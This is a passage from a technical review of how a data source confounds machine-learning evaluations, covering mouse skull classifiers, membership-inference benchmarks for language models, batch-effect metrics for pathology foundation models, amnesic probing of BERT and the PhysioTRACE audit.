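The **error-pattern check** tests whether a biologically sensible pattern of mistakes is evidence that the model learned biology. The auditor counts the errors where the predicted label shares the correct label's source and background, then compares that count with the number expected if errors were random. For example, a misclassified Sprouty mutant could be assigned to any of 15 other genes, two of which share its study and strain, so the probability of choosing one of those two by chance is 2/15. Adding these probabilities for all 20 errors gives an expected count of 2.2, compared with an actual count of 18.

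Suppose a classifier uses only a mouse's study and strain to predict which gene is mutated. For a Sprouty mutant, the only candidates are the three Sprouty genes, so every mistake confuses one Sprouty gene with another. A classifier that uses skull shape may make the same mistakes, because mutations in related genes can change the skull in similar ways. These errors therefore don't show which information a classifier uses. Researchers often study related genes together on purpose, so this ambiguity is common.

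Only eight of the 120 possible pairs of genes share a study and strain, and in the full set of errors the network confused all eight at least once. These pairs fall into four groups, and the original studies document a biological relationship for only two of the groups. The check can therefore show that a plausible pattern of errors is not additional evidence of learning, but it can't show whether a particular error came from the skull or the source.

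Finally, **cross-partition consistency** tests whether a pattern in the errors appears in both the validation and test sets. In the test set, the network tended to mistake *Spry4* for the other two Sprouty genes, which might suggest that *Spry4*'s effects are less distinctive. In the validation set, it tended to mistake *Spry2* for the other two instead. Most genes had fewer than ten test mice, so such differences could easily arise by chance. An auditor can use this check to discard patterns that appear in only one set, but a pattern that appears in both might still fail to appear in independent data, because both sets come from the same studies.

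Schuler and Schuler found the same problem outside neural networks when they trained a standard classifier on the positions of 94 anatomical landmarks on each skull. Its balanced accuracy was 0.829 on all test mice but close to chance on the studies with both controls and mutants. A different architecture would not fix a dataset in which source and label are so closely linked. When the two coincide completely, the data can't separate them, which is the identifiability problem familiar from batch effects.

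### What remained after matching

To see whether any signal survived, Schuler and Schuler selected a subset in which study, strain, life stage and sex could not predict the label. They grouped mice by study, strain and life stage, then randomly removed mice until each group had equal numbers of controls and mutants within each sex. This left 924 mice in 16 groups from seven studies. As intended, a classifier using the matched variables scored at chance.

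After retraining on this set from three random starting points, the network had an AUROC, averaged over the groups, of between 0.77 and 0.79. The best landmark classifier scored 0.72, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero in two of the three runs. Both classifiers scored above chance, so there was some real information within the groups. In several studies, much of it was skull size, because the mutants differed markedly from controls in size.

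The researchers also tested the network on each of the seven studies in turn, after training it on the other six. Its average AUROC fell to between 0.63 and 0.65, no better than the best of the simpler classifiers. Results for *Shh*, a study whose mutants had larger skulls than the controls, help explain why. The network could identify these mutants when it had trained on others from the same study. When it had trained only on the other studies, its AUROC was at or below chance, as if it had learned from them that mutants are small.

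This failure to transfer doesn't prove that the signal within studies was false. Different mutations can change the skull in different ways, so there may be no general sign of mutation to learn. Differences in scanning within a study could also produce a signal that fails to transfer. The database doesn't record which of three scanners produced each image, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

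The audit covers only one collection, an extreme case in which each gene came from a single study. Schuler and Schuler did not measure how sensitive the diagnostics are when labels and sources only partly overlap, and they set no threshold for how much confounding is too much.

### Matching the test split to the claim

Researchers can divide the same data in several ways, and each supports a different claim. The table gives AUROCs from both studies:

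| Claim | Suitable test | Pneumonia | Mouse mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works on new cases from the same sources | Random split | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| The model distinguishes the labels when the source is fixed | Comparison within each source | 0.805 and 0.733 | 0.77–0.79 |
| The model works at a new source | Hold out a whole source | 0.815 | 0.63–0.65 |

The last two mouse figures come from networks retrained on the matched set, so the drop from 0.927 reflects changes in both the training data and the test.

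A random split of a hospital's data estimates the relevant performance if the hospital will use the model only on its own patients and keeps collecting images in the same way. But it is a mistake to present the result as evidence that the model recognises the disease or will work elsewhere. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* measured the size of that mistake for ECG recordings.

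A 2024 study found that repeated random splits consistently overestimated accuracy on new sources. Holding out one source at a time gave nearly unbiased estimates, though they varied more.

Holding out a source doesn't work when a label appears only in that source. Each of the 16 mouse genes appears in only one study, so removing that study leaves no examples of the gene to learn from. Comparisons within a source are still possible if it also contains another label or its own controls. A held-out source also isn't necessarily the hardest test. The pneumonia network's estimated AUROC was higher on the held-out Indiana data than within either training hospital, although the Indiana estimate was imprecise.

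### Text that gives away its own date

Research on **membership inference** in language models had the same problem. A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Many attacks measure how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text they were trained on more accurately than other text. Evaluating an attack requires texts that were in the training data ("members") and texts that were not ("non-members"). Developers often don't publish their training data, so researchers commonly used older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members.

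Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with classifiers that never query the language model. These "blind" classifiers are surface baselines, and they beat the best published attack on every dataset. The table shows the percentage of members that each method found while wrongly flagging a small share of non-members, 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others:

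| Dataset | Best attack | Blind classifier | What gave members away |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 43.2% | 94.7% | Dates and other words |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% | Changes in the website's standard text |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 2.5% | 8.9% | Characters missing from machine-translated non-members |
| arXiv papers from adjacent months | 2.5% | 2.7% | Changes in research vocabulary |

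For WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. To prevent this, the Gutenberg dataset draws both groups of books from the same period, 1850 to 1910. But the website had added the two groups at different times, and details had changed, such as the ending of a web link, which went from ".htm" to ".html".

The margin was small in some cases, including the arXiv papers in the table. A blind classifier's success shows that the benchmark can't distinguish an attack that detects training data from one that detects old text. It doesn't show that the attacks relied on dates or formatting, just as the study-only classifier didn't show what the mouse network used.

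Random splits largely remove this problem. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2024) found that a word-count classifier scored close to chance on random splits of the Pile, a public training dataset. Filtering such a split can bring the problem back. One benchmark removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data, because some non-members closely resemble training texts. The non-members that passed the strictest filter were unusual texts, and the word-count classifier's AUROC rose as high as 0.86. *SoK* also warns that a chance-level score doesn't prove members and non-members are alike, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss.

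Newer benchmarks build the comparison more carefully. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose developers published the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. For a given saved copy, it treats data used before that point as members and data used after it as non-members. Since the developers shuffled the data, the two groups should differ only by chance. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, and none of the six attacks did significantly better than chance on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

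*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. For some web data, it used texts just above and just below the quality score that the model's developers had required for training. Word-count classifiers scored within 0.02 of chance, although the matching partly guaranteed this by making word frequencies similar. The best attacks had an average AUROC of 0.68, and attacks worked much better on specially written maths problems than on ordinary web text. Training data can therefore be detected in some models, but the signal is usually weaker than the older benchmarks suggested. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with an attack that takes more compute because it trains many comparison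 models. The attack succeeded, but its AUROC was below 0.7 in practical settings.

Shi and colleagues also tested the attacks without the matching. On one collection of mathematical web pages, one attack's AUROC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. A difference between sources can therefore hide a real signal or produce a false one, so a low score on a confounded benchmark is no more trustworthy than a high one.

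## Measuring how strongly representations encode their source

Much of the research on how strongly a representation *h* encodes its source *u* comes from digital pathology. Developers in this field train **foundation models**, large networks that learn from huge collections of tissue images and turn each small image patch into a vector. Other researchers reuse these vectors for tasks such as finding tumours. Patches from two hospitals often differ visibly in colour because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently.

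Researchers can train a probe to predict the source, count how often neighboring patches share a source, compare distances within and between sources, or calculate how much of the variation is associated with the source. These methods can give conflicting results for the same model.

### Probing for the source

The most direct measurement is a probe's accuracy at recovering *u* from *h* on examples outside its training set. Chance is 50% for two equally common hospitals and 20% for five. The probabilities that the probe assigns also give a bound in bits. Let *L* be the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct source. Then the information that the representation holds about the source is

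*I*(*h*; *U*) ≥ *H*(*U*) − *L*

where *H*(*U*) is the entropy of the source, which is 1 bit for two equally common hospitals. If the probe always gives the correct hospital a probability of 0.9, *L* is 0.15, so the representation holds at least 0.85 bits about the hospital.

A probe's score is only a lower bound on how strongly a representation encodes its source, so a low score doesn't prove that the source is absent. For example, a linear probe would miss a source that shows up only in whether two coordinates have the same sign. A high score can also be misleading. The probe may be detecting the slide instead of the hospital if patches from one slide appear in both the training and test sets, or the disease if one hospital treats sicker patients.

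In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine foundation models on two public collections, one of lung tumours from five sites and one of lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals. To guard against both problems, they divided the data by patient and used collections that each covered a single organ and disease, although the stage of the lung cancers varied somewhat between sites. Linear probes identified the hospital almost perfectly in the lymph-node collection and with over 90% accuracy for most models in the lung collection.

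Pathologists' usual remedy is **stain normalisation**, which adjusts the colours of each patch to match a reference. Kömen and colleagues tried two common versions. Both made source prediction less accurate, but for most models the linear probes still exceeded 97% accuracy on the lymph nodes and 80% on the lung tumours. Accuracy fell more for two simpler classifiers that rely on distances between patches. The researchers inferred that normalisation removes the most prominent parts of a hospital's signature and leaves subtler ones that a linear probe can still find.

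A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how prominent the source is in a representation. A probe can identify the hospital perfectly from either of two representations, even if one groups patches mainly by tissue and the other mainly by hospital. Looking at which patches lie close together can distinguish these cases.

### Counting a patch's neighbours

Take a tumour patch from hospital A and find the ten patches whose representations are closest to its own. Suppose they are:

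| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5 | 1 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

Each of the two hospitals supplies half of the dataset's patches, and half of each hospital's patches show tumour. If the representation did not encode the hospital, about five of the ten neighbours would come from each hospital, but here the split is eight to two.

Two tests from single-cell genomics, which measures gene activity in individual cells, turn such counts into scores. Büttner, Miao and colleagues, in *A test metric for assessing single-cell RNA-seq batch correction*, introduced **kBET**, the *k*-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test. It compares the sources of a point's *k* nearest neighbours with the sources of the whole dataset:

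χ² = Σ (*n*[*s*] − *k*·*p*[*s*])² / (*k*·*p*[*s*])

Here *n*[*s*] is the number of neighbours from source *s*, and *p*[*s*] is that source's share of the dataset. For the example patch, χ² = (8 − 5)²/5 + (2 − 5)²/5 = 3.6. With two sources, the usual 5% threshold is 3.84, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the sources are well mixed. kBET repeats this test for many points and reports the fraction of neighbourhoods where it rejects that hypothesis. A fraction near 0 means good mixing, and a fraction near 1 means a strong batch effect.

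The result depends on *k*. If the same patch had 20 neighbours in the same proportions, 16 from hospital A and four from B, χ² would be 7.2 and the test would reject. *Comparison of Scanpy-based algorithms to remove the batch effect* handles this by averaging the rejection rate over several values of *k*.

kBET has a worse problem when the mix of tissue differs between hospitals. Suppose hospital A supplies 80% of the tumour patches and hospital B supplies 80% of the normal ones. A representation that sorted tissue perfectly and ignored the hospital would place each tumour patch among other tumour patches, 80% of them from hospital A. kBET would compare that 80% with hospital A's 50% share of all patches and report a batch effect. To avoid this, *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* runs the test separately within each cell type. This requires each type to occur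 in several batches, so it can't help when labels are source-nested.

The other test is **LISI**, the local inverse Simpson's index, which estimates how many sources are effectively present around a point:

LISI = 1 / Σ *p*²

Here, *p* is each source's share of the neighbourhood. As *BEENE* explains, LISI chooses neighbours using the local distribution of distances instead of a fixed *k*, but the ten neighbours above are enough to show the calculation. For the hospital, LISI is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47, on a scale from 1 for no mixing to 2 for complete mixing of two equal sources. Researchers can apply the same formula to the construct, in this case tissue, where a low value is better because it means that samples of the same tissue cluster together. For tissue, the example gives 1/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 1.92, so this neighbourhood is sorted more by hospital than by tissue.

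*FedscGen*, a study of batch correction, treats a LISI close to the number of batches as a sign of good mixing. That holds only when the batches are similar in size. If one hospital supplied 95% of the patches, even perfect mixing would give a LISI of only 1.10.

### The robustness index and its two scales

kBET and LISI each examine one label at a time. The **robustness index** compares the construct and the source directly, but researchers have published two definitions under the same name.

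De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, define it as a ratio. They count the neighbours that share a patch's tissue class, count those that share its hospital, add up each count over all patches, and divide the first total by the second. The example patch has six tumour neighbours and eight from hospital A, so

ratio = 6/8 = 0.75.

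PathoROB, a later benchmark by an overlapping team, uses a proportion. It ignores neighbours that match the patch on both tissue and hospital, because their closeness could come from either. It also ignores those that match on neither. That leaves one tumour patch from hospital B, whose closeness suggests that the representation captures tissue, and three normal patches from hospital A, whose closeness suggests that it captures the hospital:

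proportion = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

The proportion runs from 0 to 1. For the same neighbours, the ratio and the proportion always fall on the same side of their midpoints, 1 and 0.5 respectively, but their distances from those midpoints can differ greatly. Adding 90 more tumour patches from hospital A to the neighbourhood would raise the ratio to 96/98, or 0.98, but leave the proportion at 0.25. Many neighbours that match on both properties can therefore make a strong hospital effect look negligible on the ratio scale.

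The midpoints are also neutral only when the numbers of classes and hospitals are similar. With two equally common tissue classes and five equally common hospitals, a random representation would place a patch next to same-class patches 50% of the time and same-hospital patches 20% of the time. The ratio would be 2.5 and the proportion 0.8, even though it contained no information about tissue.

De Jong and colleagues avoided this problem. They used 2,000 patches, 100 from each available combination of five cancer types and five centres. Two patches picked at random would have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre, so a ratio of 1 is neutral. Perfect sorting by cancer type with no trace of the centre would give a ratio of about 4 in this dataset, rather than the near-infinite ratio they describe as ideal, because some neighbours would still come from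 the same centre by chance.

Of the ten models they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. They also examined the mistakes of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common class among its neighbours. For two cancer types that all five centres had supplied, they looked at the neighbours that belonged to the wrongly predicted class. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

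### Pathology models on a common benchmark

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) used PathoROB to test 20 models on data from 34 medical centres and found robustness deficits in every model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that scores in the 2025 preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores are proportions, so they can't be compared directly with Virchow2's earlier 1.2. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that probes identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best, as did models that combine images with text reports. More recently, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reported raising the average score across ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

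A model's index also depends on the dataset. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, applied PathoROB's definition to its Camelyon data, which contain tumour and normal patches from lymph nodes. The table compares six models that also appear in de Jong and colleagues' study:

| Model | Ratio (de Jong and colleagues) | Proportion on Camelyon (Grisi and colleagues) | Accuracy of predicting the centre on Camelyon |
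|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.806 | 95.7% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.751 | 94.4% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.515 | 98.6% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.108 | 99.9% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.009 | 100.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.019 | 99.9% |

On Camelyon, about three quarters of Virchow's informative neighbours match the patch's tissue, compared with about a tenth of UNI's, although UNI looks only slightly worse on the ratio scale. Virchow and UNI2-h score below the midpoint in the first column and above it in the second. The change of formula can't explain this, so it must come from differences in the patches, centres, tissue classes or numbers of neighbours.

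Each model's Camelyon score is based on only 10% to 46% of the patches, and the subset differs between models. The index ignores neighbours that match a patch on both tissue and hospital, as the closest ones usually do. In Camelyon, the first informative neighbour typically appeared at about rank 149. PathoROB's procedure chooses *k* by how well neighbours predict the tissue class, which gave *k* = 11, so most patches had no informative neighbour among their nearest 11. Between 67% and 100% of patches contributed on two other PathoROB datasets, where *k* was 61 and 71.

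Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that gives every patch a score. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same tissue from another hospital, and the five nearest with different tissue from the same hospital. If the average distances to these groups are *d*(tissue) and *d*(hospital), then

margin = [*d*(hospital) − *d*(tissue)] / [*d*(hospital) + *d*(tissue)].

A positive margin means that patches with the same tissue are closer. Virchow2's median margin on Camelyon was 0.20, so different-tissue patches from the same hospital were 1.5 times as far away as matching tissue from the other hospital. Yet 12.9% of its patches had a margin of zero or below. CONCH, a model trained on images and text, had the same median, but 22.5% of its patches were at or below zero, as were 99.3% for Hibou-L, the lowest-ranked model. An average score can therefore hide many patches for which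 the hospital matters more than the tissue.

The margin describes individual patches better than the robustness index does, but the two ranked the 20 models similarly (rank correlation 0.95). Ranking the models by how poorly a simple neighbour-based classifier predicted the hospital would have given nearly the same order (its accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the margin and −0.95 with the index). The classifier identified tissue almost perfectly for nearly every model, so the models differed mainly in the strength of their hospital signal.

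### Silhouette width

Neighbour counts discard everything beyond the nearest points. **Silhouette width** uses average distances instead. For a given patch, let *a* be its average distance to other patches from its own source and *b* its average distance to those from the nearest other source:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.2. An average silhouette near 1 across all patches means that the sources form tight, separate clusters, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

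A probe can detect the source even when the groups overlap. Suppose a representation has 1,000 coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1, and hospital B adds 6 to one of them. Typical distances are about √2,000 = 44.7 within a hospital and √2,036 = 45.1 between hospitals, so the silhouette is only about 0.01. A probe that uses only that coordinate would still identify the hospital 99.9% of the time, because each hospital's average lies three standard deviations from the halfway point. Noise in the other 999 coordinates makes up most of the overall distance and obscures the difference between hospitals, but a probe can give those coordinates zero weight.

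Ebbert and Della Corte found a similar gap in real data. Their benchmark contains patches from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient. With slide identity as the source, silhouettes for seven models were only 0.018 to 0.091. But a classifier named the correct slide 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Of each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, 55% to 64% on average came from its own slide. An auditor who used only the silhouette might have concluded that these models barely encoded the slide.

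In a study of skin tumours, the silhouette agreed much more closely with the robustness index. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, used 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. They averaged the patch representations for each slide, reduced the result to two dimensions and calculated the silhouette by hospital. It ranged from 0.028 for a model called KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP, whose developers collected its training images from Twitter. Models whose representations clustered more by hospital tended to score lower on the robustness index, with a correlation of magnitude 0.89 across eight models.

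Meseguer and colleagues reduced the dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep close points together but can distort larger distances. Their silhouette score therefore describes the two-dimensional map, where clusters may look much more distinct than in the original representation. The score is easier to use than the robustness index because it needs only hospital labels. But if hospitals treat different kinds of patients, it can't show whether the clusters come from the scanner or the disease.

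### Dividing the variation between source and construct

A **variance partition** estimates how much of the variation in a representation goes with the source and how much with the construct. Gene-expression researchers often use **principal variance component analysis** (PVCA). *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study* describes the procedure. The analyst first finds the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and keeps enough of them to cover most of the variation. A statistical model then divides the variation along each component between the factors of interest, such as hospital and tissue, and an unexplained remainder. Finally, the analyst averages these shares, giving more weight to components with more variation:

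share[*f*] = Σ *λ*[*c*]·*v*[*f*, *c*] / Σ *λ*[*c*]

Here *λ*[*c*] is the variation along component *c*, and *v*[*f*, *c*] is the fraction of that variation associated with factor *f*. Suppose one component accounts for 60% of all variation, with 70% of that associated with the hospital and 10% with tissue. Another accounts for 20%, with 10% of that associated with the hospital and 50% with tissue. Across these two components, the hospital's share of the variation is (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1)/0.8 = 55%, and the tissue's is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5)/0.8 = 20%.

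In one microarray dataset, *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* attributed 30.4% of the variation to batch and only 1.4% to the biological groups. It attributed another 22.1% to the interaction between them, meaning that the difference between groups varied from batch to batch. After correction with a version of ComBat, the batch share fell to zero and the biological share rose to 17.1%.

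PVCA can't separate factors that vary together. *Batch correction methods for nontarget chemical analysis data* shows this with wastewater samples that were all measured in a single batch. The researchers assigned each sample the batch number from another version of the experiment. These labels could not have affected the measurements, but PVCA attributed about 15% of the variation to them. Samples from the same month always had the same batch number, so PVCA attributed changes over time to the false batches. With source-nested labels, a large share of variation attributed to the source could likewise be partly or entirely due to the construct.

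A small share can also be misleading, because PVCA measures how large a signal is, and a classifier can learn to amplify a small one. In the 1,000-coordinate example, the hospital accounts for less than 1% of the total variation (9 out of 1,009), yet a probe can identify it almost perfectly.

### Why training preserves the source

Pathology foundation models learn mostly by **self-supervised training**, which uses images without diagnostic labels. One common form makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and trains the network to give them similar representations and other images different ones. Both versions come from the same slide, so they share its stain, thickness and scanner. These features help the network match the two versions and distinguish them from images made elsewhere, and the training procedure does not mark them as less important than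 the shape of the cells.

Developers can discourage this by randomly changing the colours of each version, which makes colour a less reliable clue. But they have to anticipate each technical difference, and a hospital's signature can remain in features such as sharpness or texture. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that self-supervised methods are designed to capture any differences in the data. A larger collection doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to recognise the source, because doing so can remain useful however many sources there are.

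Language models probably retain source information for a similar reason. They learn to predict the next word, and recognising an exam paper or an old news article helps them do that. Clues such as dates and the endings of web links can make simple classifiers appear to work as membership-inference attacks, and the same clues are available to a language model. A researcher who probes the model's activations for the source should therefore compare the probe with a baseline that uses only surface features of the same texts.

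Researchers can also apply the neighbour counts to prompts. For example, they could check whether a test question written as casual chat lies closer to test questions in exam format or to real requests in casual chat.

### What a high score predicts

A classifier can use a strong source signal as a shortcut, but whether it learns to do so also depends on the training data. In their 2024 study, Kömen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect tumour from each model's representations, varying how strongly tumour status was associated with the two hospitals in the lymph-node collection. At one extreme, half of each hospital's training patches were tumour. At the other, every tumour patch came from one hospital and every normal patch from the other. The test data always used this second arrangement with the hospitals swapped.

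With balanced training data, tumour classification accuracy was above 90%, even though the hospital could be decoded almost perfectly. When tumour status matched the hospital exactly in the training data, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. That is an unfair test of a representation, because no training example separates hospital from tumour. The intermediate cases are more informative. Accuracy had already dropped considerably when 83% of one hospital's patches and 17% of the other's were tumour.

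Newer models such as UNI and Virchow performed slightly better in these intermediate cases, although linear probes generally recovered the hospital more accurately from newer models. A newer model can encode both the source and the construct more clearly than an older one, and a probe for the source alone would then make the newer model look worse. Ebbert and Della Corte found that HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, encoded the slide most strongly of the seven models, but was also the best at grading tissue on slides the classifier had not been trained on (59.7% accuracy, against 47.2% to 51.9% for the others). With only nine slides, this is weak evidence about how the models rank, but it shows that strong source encoding and better grading can occur together.

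Measures that compare the source with the construct have predicted failures better. Grisi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers while gradually increasing the association between hospital and tissue. Models with higher margins lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The original robustness index did about as well. The correlations were lower, from 0.64 to 0.85, for hospitals outside the training data, where a classifier can fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Because the association was deliberately built into the training data, these results indicate which representations are more vulnerable, but not how often classifiers in use rely on the hospital.

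A study of single-cell data shows why the balance of the data matters as much as decodability. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two foundation models, scGPT and Geneformer, and audited whether technical information leaks into scores for relationships between genes. Classifiers identified the laboratory method with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, and the donor with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 in lung data and 0.85 to 0.87 in immune data. The audit used features of gene pairs and relied on correlations instead of the models' internals, so it doesn't measure what scGPT or Geneformer encode.

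Kendiukhov then resampled the data so that each donor contributed equally. In the lung data, the gene-pair scores hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.997 between the old and new values. In the immune data, the correlation was 0.929, and 17.1% of the scores changed sign. The donor was easier to identify in the lung data, perhaps partly because there were only four donors, compared with 21 in the immune data. But the lung data were already well balanced, so the donors had much less influence on the result.

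## Testing whether predictions depend on the source

To test whether a model's predictions depend on the source, a researcher has to change the source information, or its association with the label, and see whether the predictions change. Decoding the source from the model's representations isn't enough, because a model can encode the source without using it to make predictions.

### Removing a property from a language model

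In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran such a test on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They reasoned that if BERT uses a property such as a word's part of speech, removing that property from the representation should make BERT's predictions worse. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common value.

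Deleting any part of a representation can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows four of the six properties they studied:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common value | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
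| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could usually tell whether a word started a phrase, but removing that information just before the final prediction did not hurt word prediction. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish a general pattern, but the phrase result shows that a probe can detect a property that is irrelevant to a prediction.

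The random comparison matters in the last row, where removing syntactic role took 738 directions and deleting that many at random was enough to destroy most of BERT's ability to predict words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. With the original removal method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used those two properties. The result was clearer with a gentler method that deletes one direction per class. Removing syntactic role lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while deleting as many random directions left it at 94.0%.

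A removal method can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by damaging other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats these as a trade-off and combines them in one score, so a method can't do well by removing nothing.

### Encoding and use in medical images

Medical-imaging researchers faced the same question when they found that networks trained to detect disease also encoded patients' race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a preprint on chest X-rays, compared such a network with one trained only on everyday photographs. Probes recognised race from chest X-rays about equally well with either network (AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 and 0.77 to 0.79). Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The photograph network was not trained on X-rays,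 so it couldn't have learned to use race for diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues concluded that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses race.

The same holds for the source of an image. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) probed networks for the site where a brain scan was taken, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes scored 0.948 on a pretrained network and 0.956 on an untrained copy. Without any network, the raw scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points gave a score of 0.95.

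In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and gave each a second output that predicted the patient's age. By changing how this output influenced training, including reversing its effect, they produced 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees. If a network uses age as a shortcut, encoding age more strongly should make its error rates vary more with age.

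In the original data, the rank correlation between age encoding and this inequality was 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers selected training data with a stronger link between age and disease, and was not significant when they balanced the ages. Even among networks that encoded age equally well, predicting it to within about nine years on average, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

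Brown and colleagues also studied a network for skin conditions, using data in which patients with acne averaged 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age strongly and performed unequally across ages, but the correlation between the two was not significant (0.18, *p* = 0.07). This is only slightly below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the X-ray data, so it is weak evidence that no shortcut existed. The method also requires training many new networks, so it tests a way of training rather than one finished model.

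### The PhysioTRACE audit

PhysioTRACE, the audit that Mussabayeva and colleagues published in September 2026, works on a finished **encoder**, the network that turns a recording into a representation. The auditor leaves the encoder unchanged and fits simple linear classifiers, called **task heads**, to its representations. Two heads matter most:

- The **exposed head** learns to predict the diagnosis from data in which source and diagnosis are associated.
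- The **control head** learns the same task from the same representations, after the auditor has weighted the examples so that source and diagnosis are independent.

Both heads then stay fixed. If reversing the association worsens the exposed head's predictions more than the control head's, the exposed head relied on that association. The audit has four steps, which Mussabayeva and colleagues call Recover, Stress, Intervene and Verify.

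### Recover: measuring the source in bits

The auditor first trains a linear probe to predict the source and calculates its **Linear Provenance Information** (LPI) on *N* held-out recordings:

LPI = (1/*N*) Σ log₂ [*q*(*u* | *h*) / *q*₀(*u*)]

Here *q*(*u* | *h*) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct source given the representation, and *q*₀(*u*) is that source's share of the training data. LPI therefore measures how much better the probe predicts the source than a baseline that uses only how common each source is.

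In a dataset of brain recordings with three equally common electrode references, *q*₀ = 1/3. If the probe gives a recording's correct reference a probability of 0.9, that recording contributes log₂(0.9 / 0.333) = 1.43 bits. The maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At a probability of 0.1, the recording contributes −1.74 bits, and at 0.01 it contributes −5.06 bits. A few confident mistakes can therefore cancel many correct answers, so the auditor uses separate validation data to adjust probabilities that are too extreme.

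When sources are equally common, LPI equals the lower bound *H*(*U*) − *L* on the information in a representation. LPI does not affect the audit's verdict.

#### Counting people instead of trials

Mussabayeva and colleagues calculated LPI for eight encoders on brain responses from three brain–computer interface experiments. The test data contained 15,312 trials from only four people. Trials from the same person share that person's anatomy and habits, so they aren't independent checks on how an encoder would perform with someone new.

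The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeatedly draws a new sample from the test data and recalculates the score. Drawing individual trials gave confidence intervals 14 to 31 times narrower than drawing people, with all of each person's trials kept together. For an encoder called BIOT, the LPI was 0.41 bits, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.43 when the researchers drew trials and −0.33 to 0.93 when they drew people. The wider interval includes zero, and the LPI was −0.65 bits for one of the four people.

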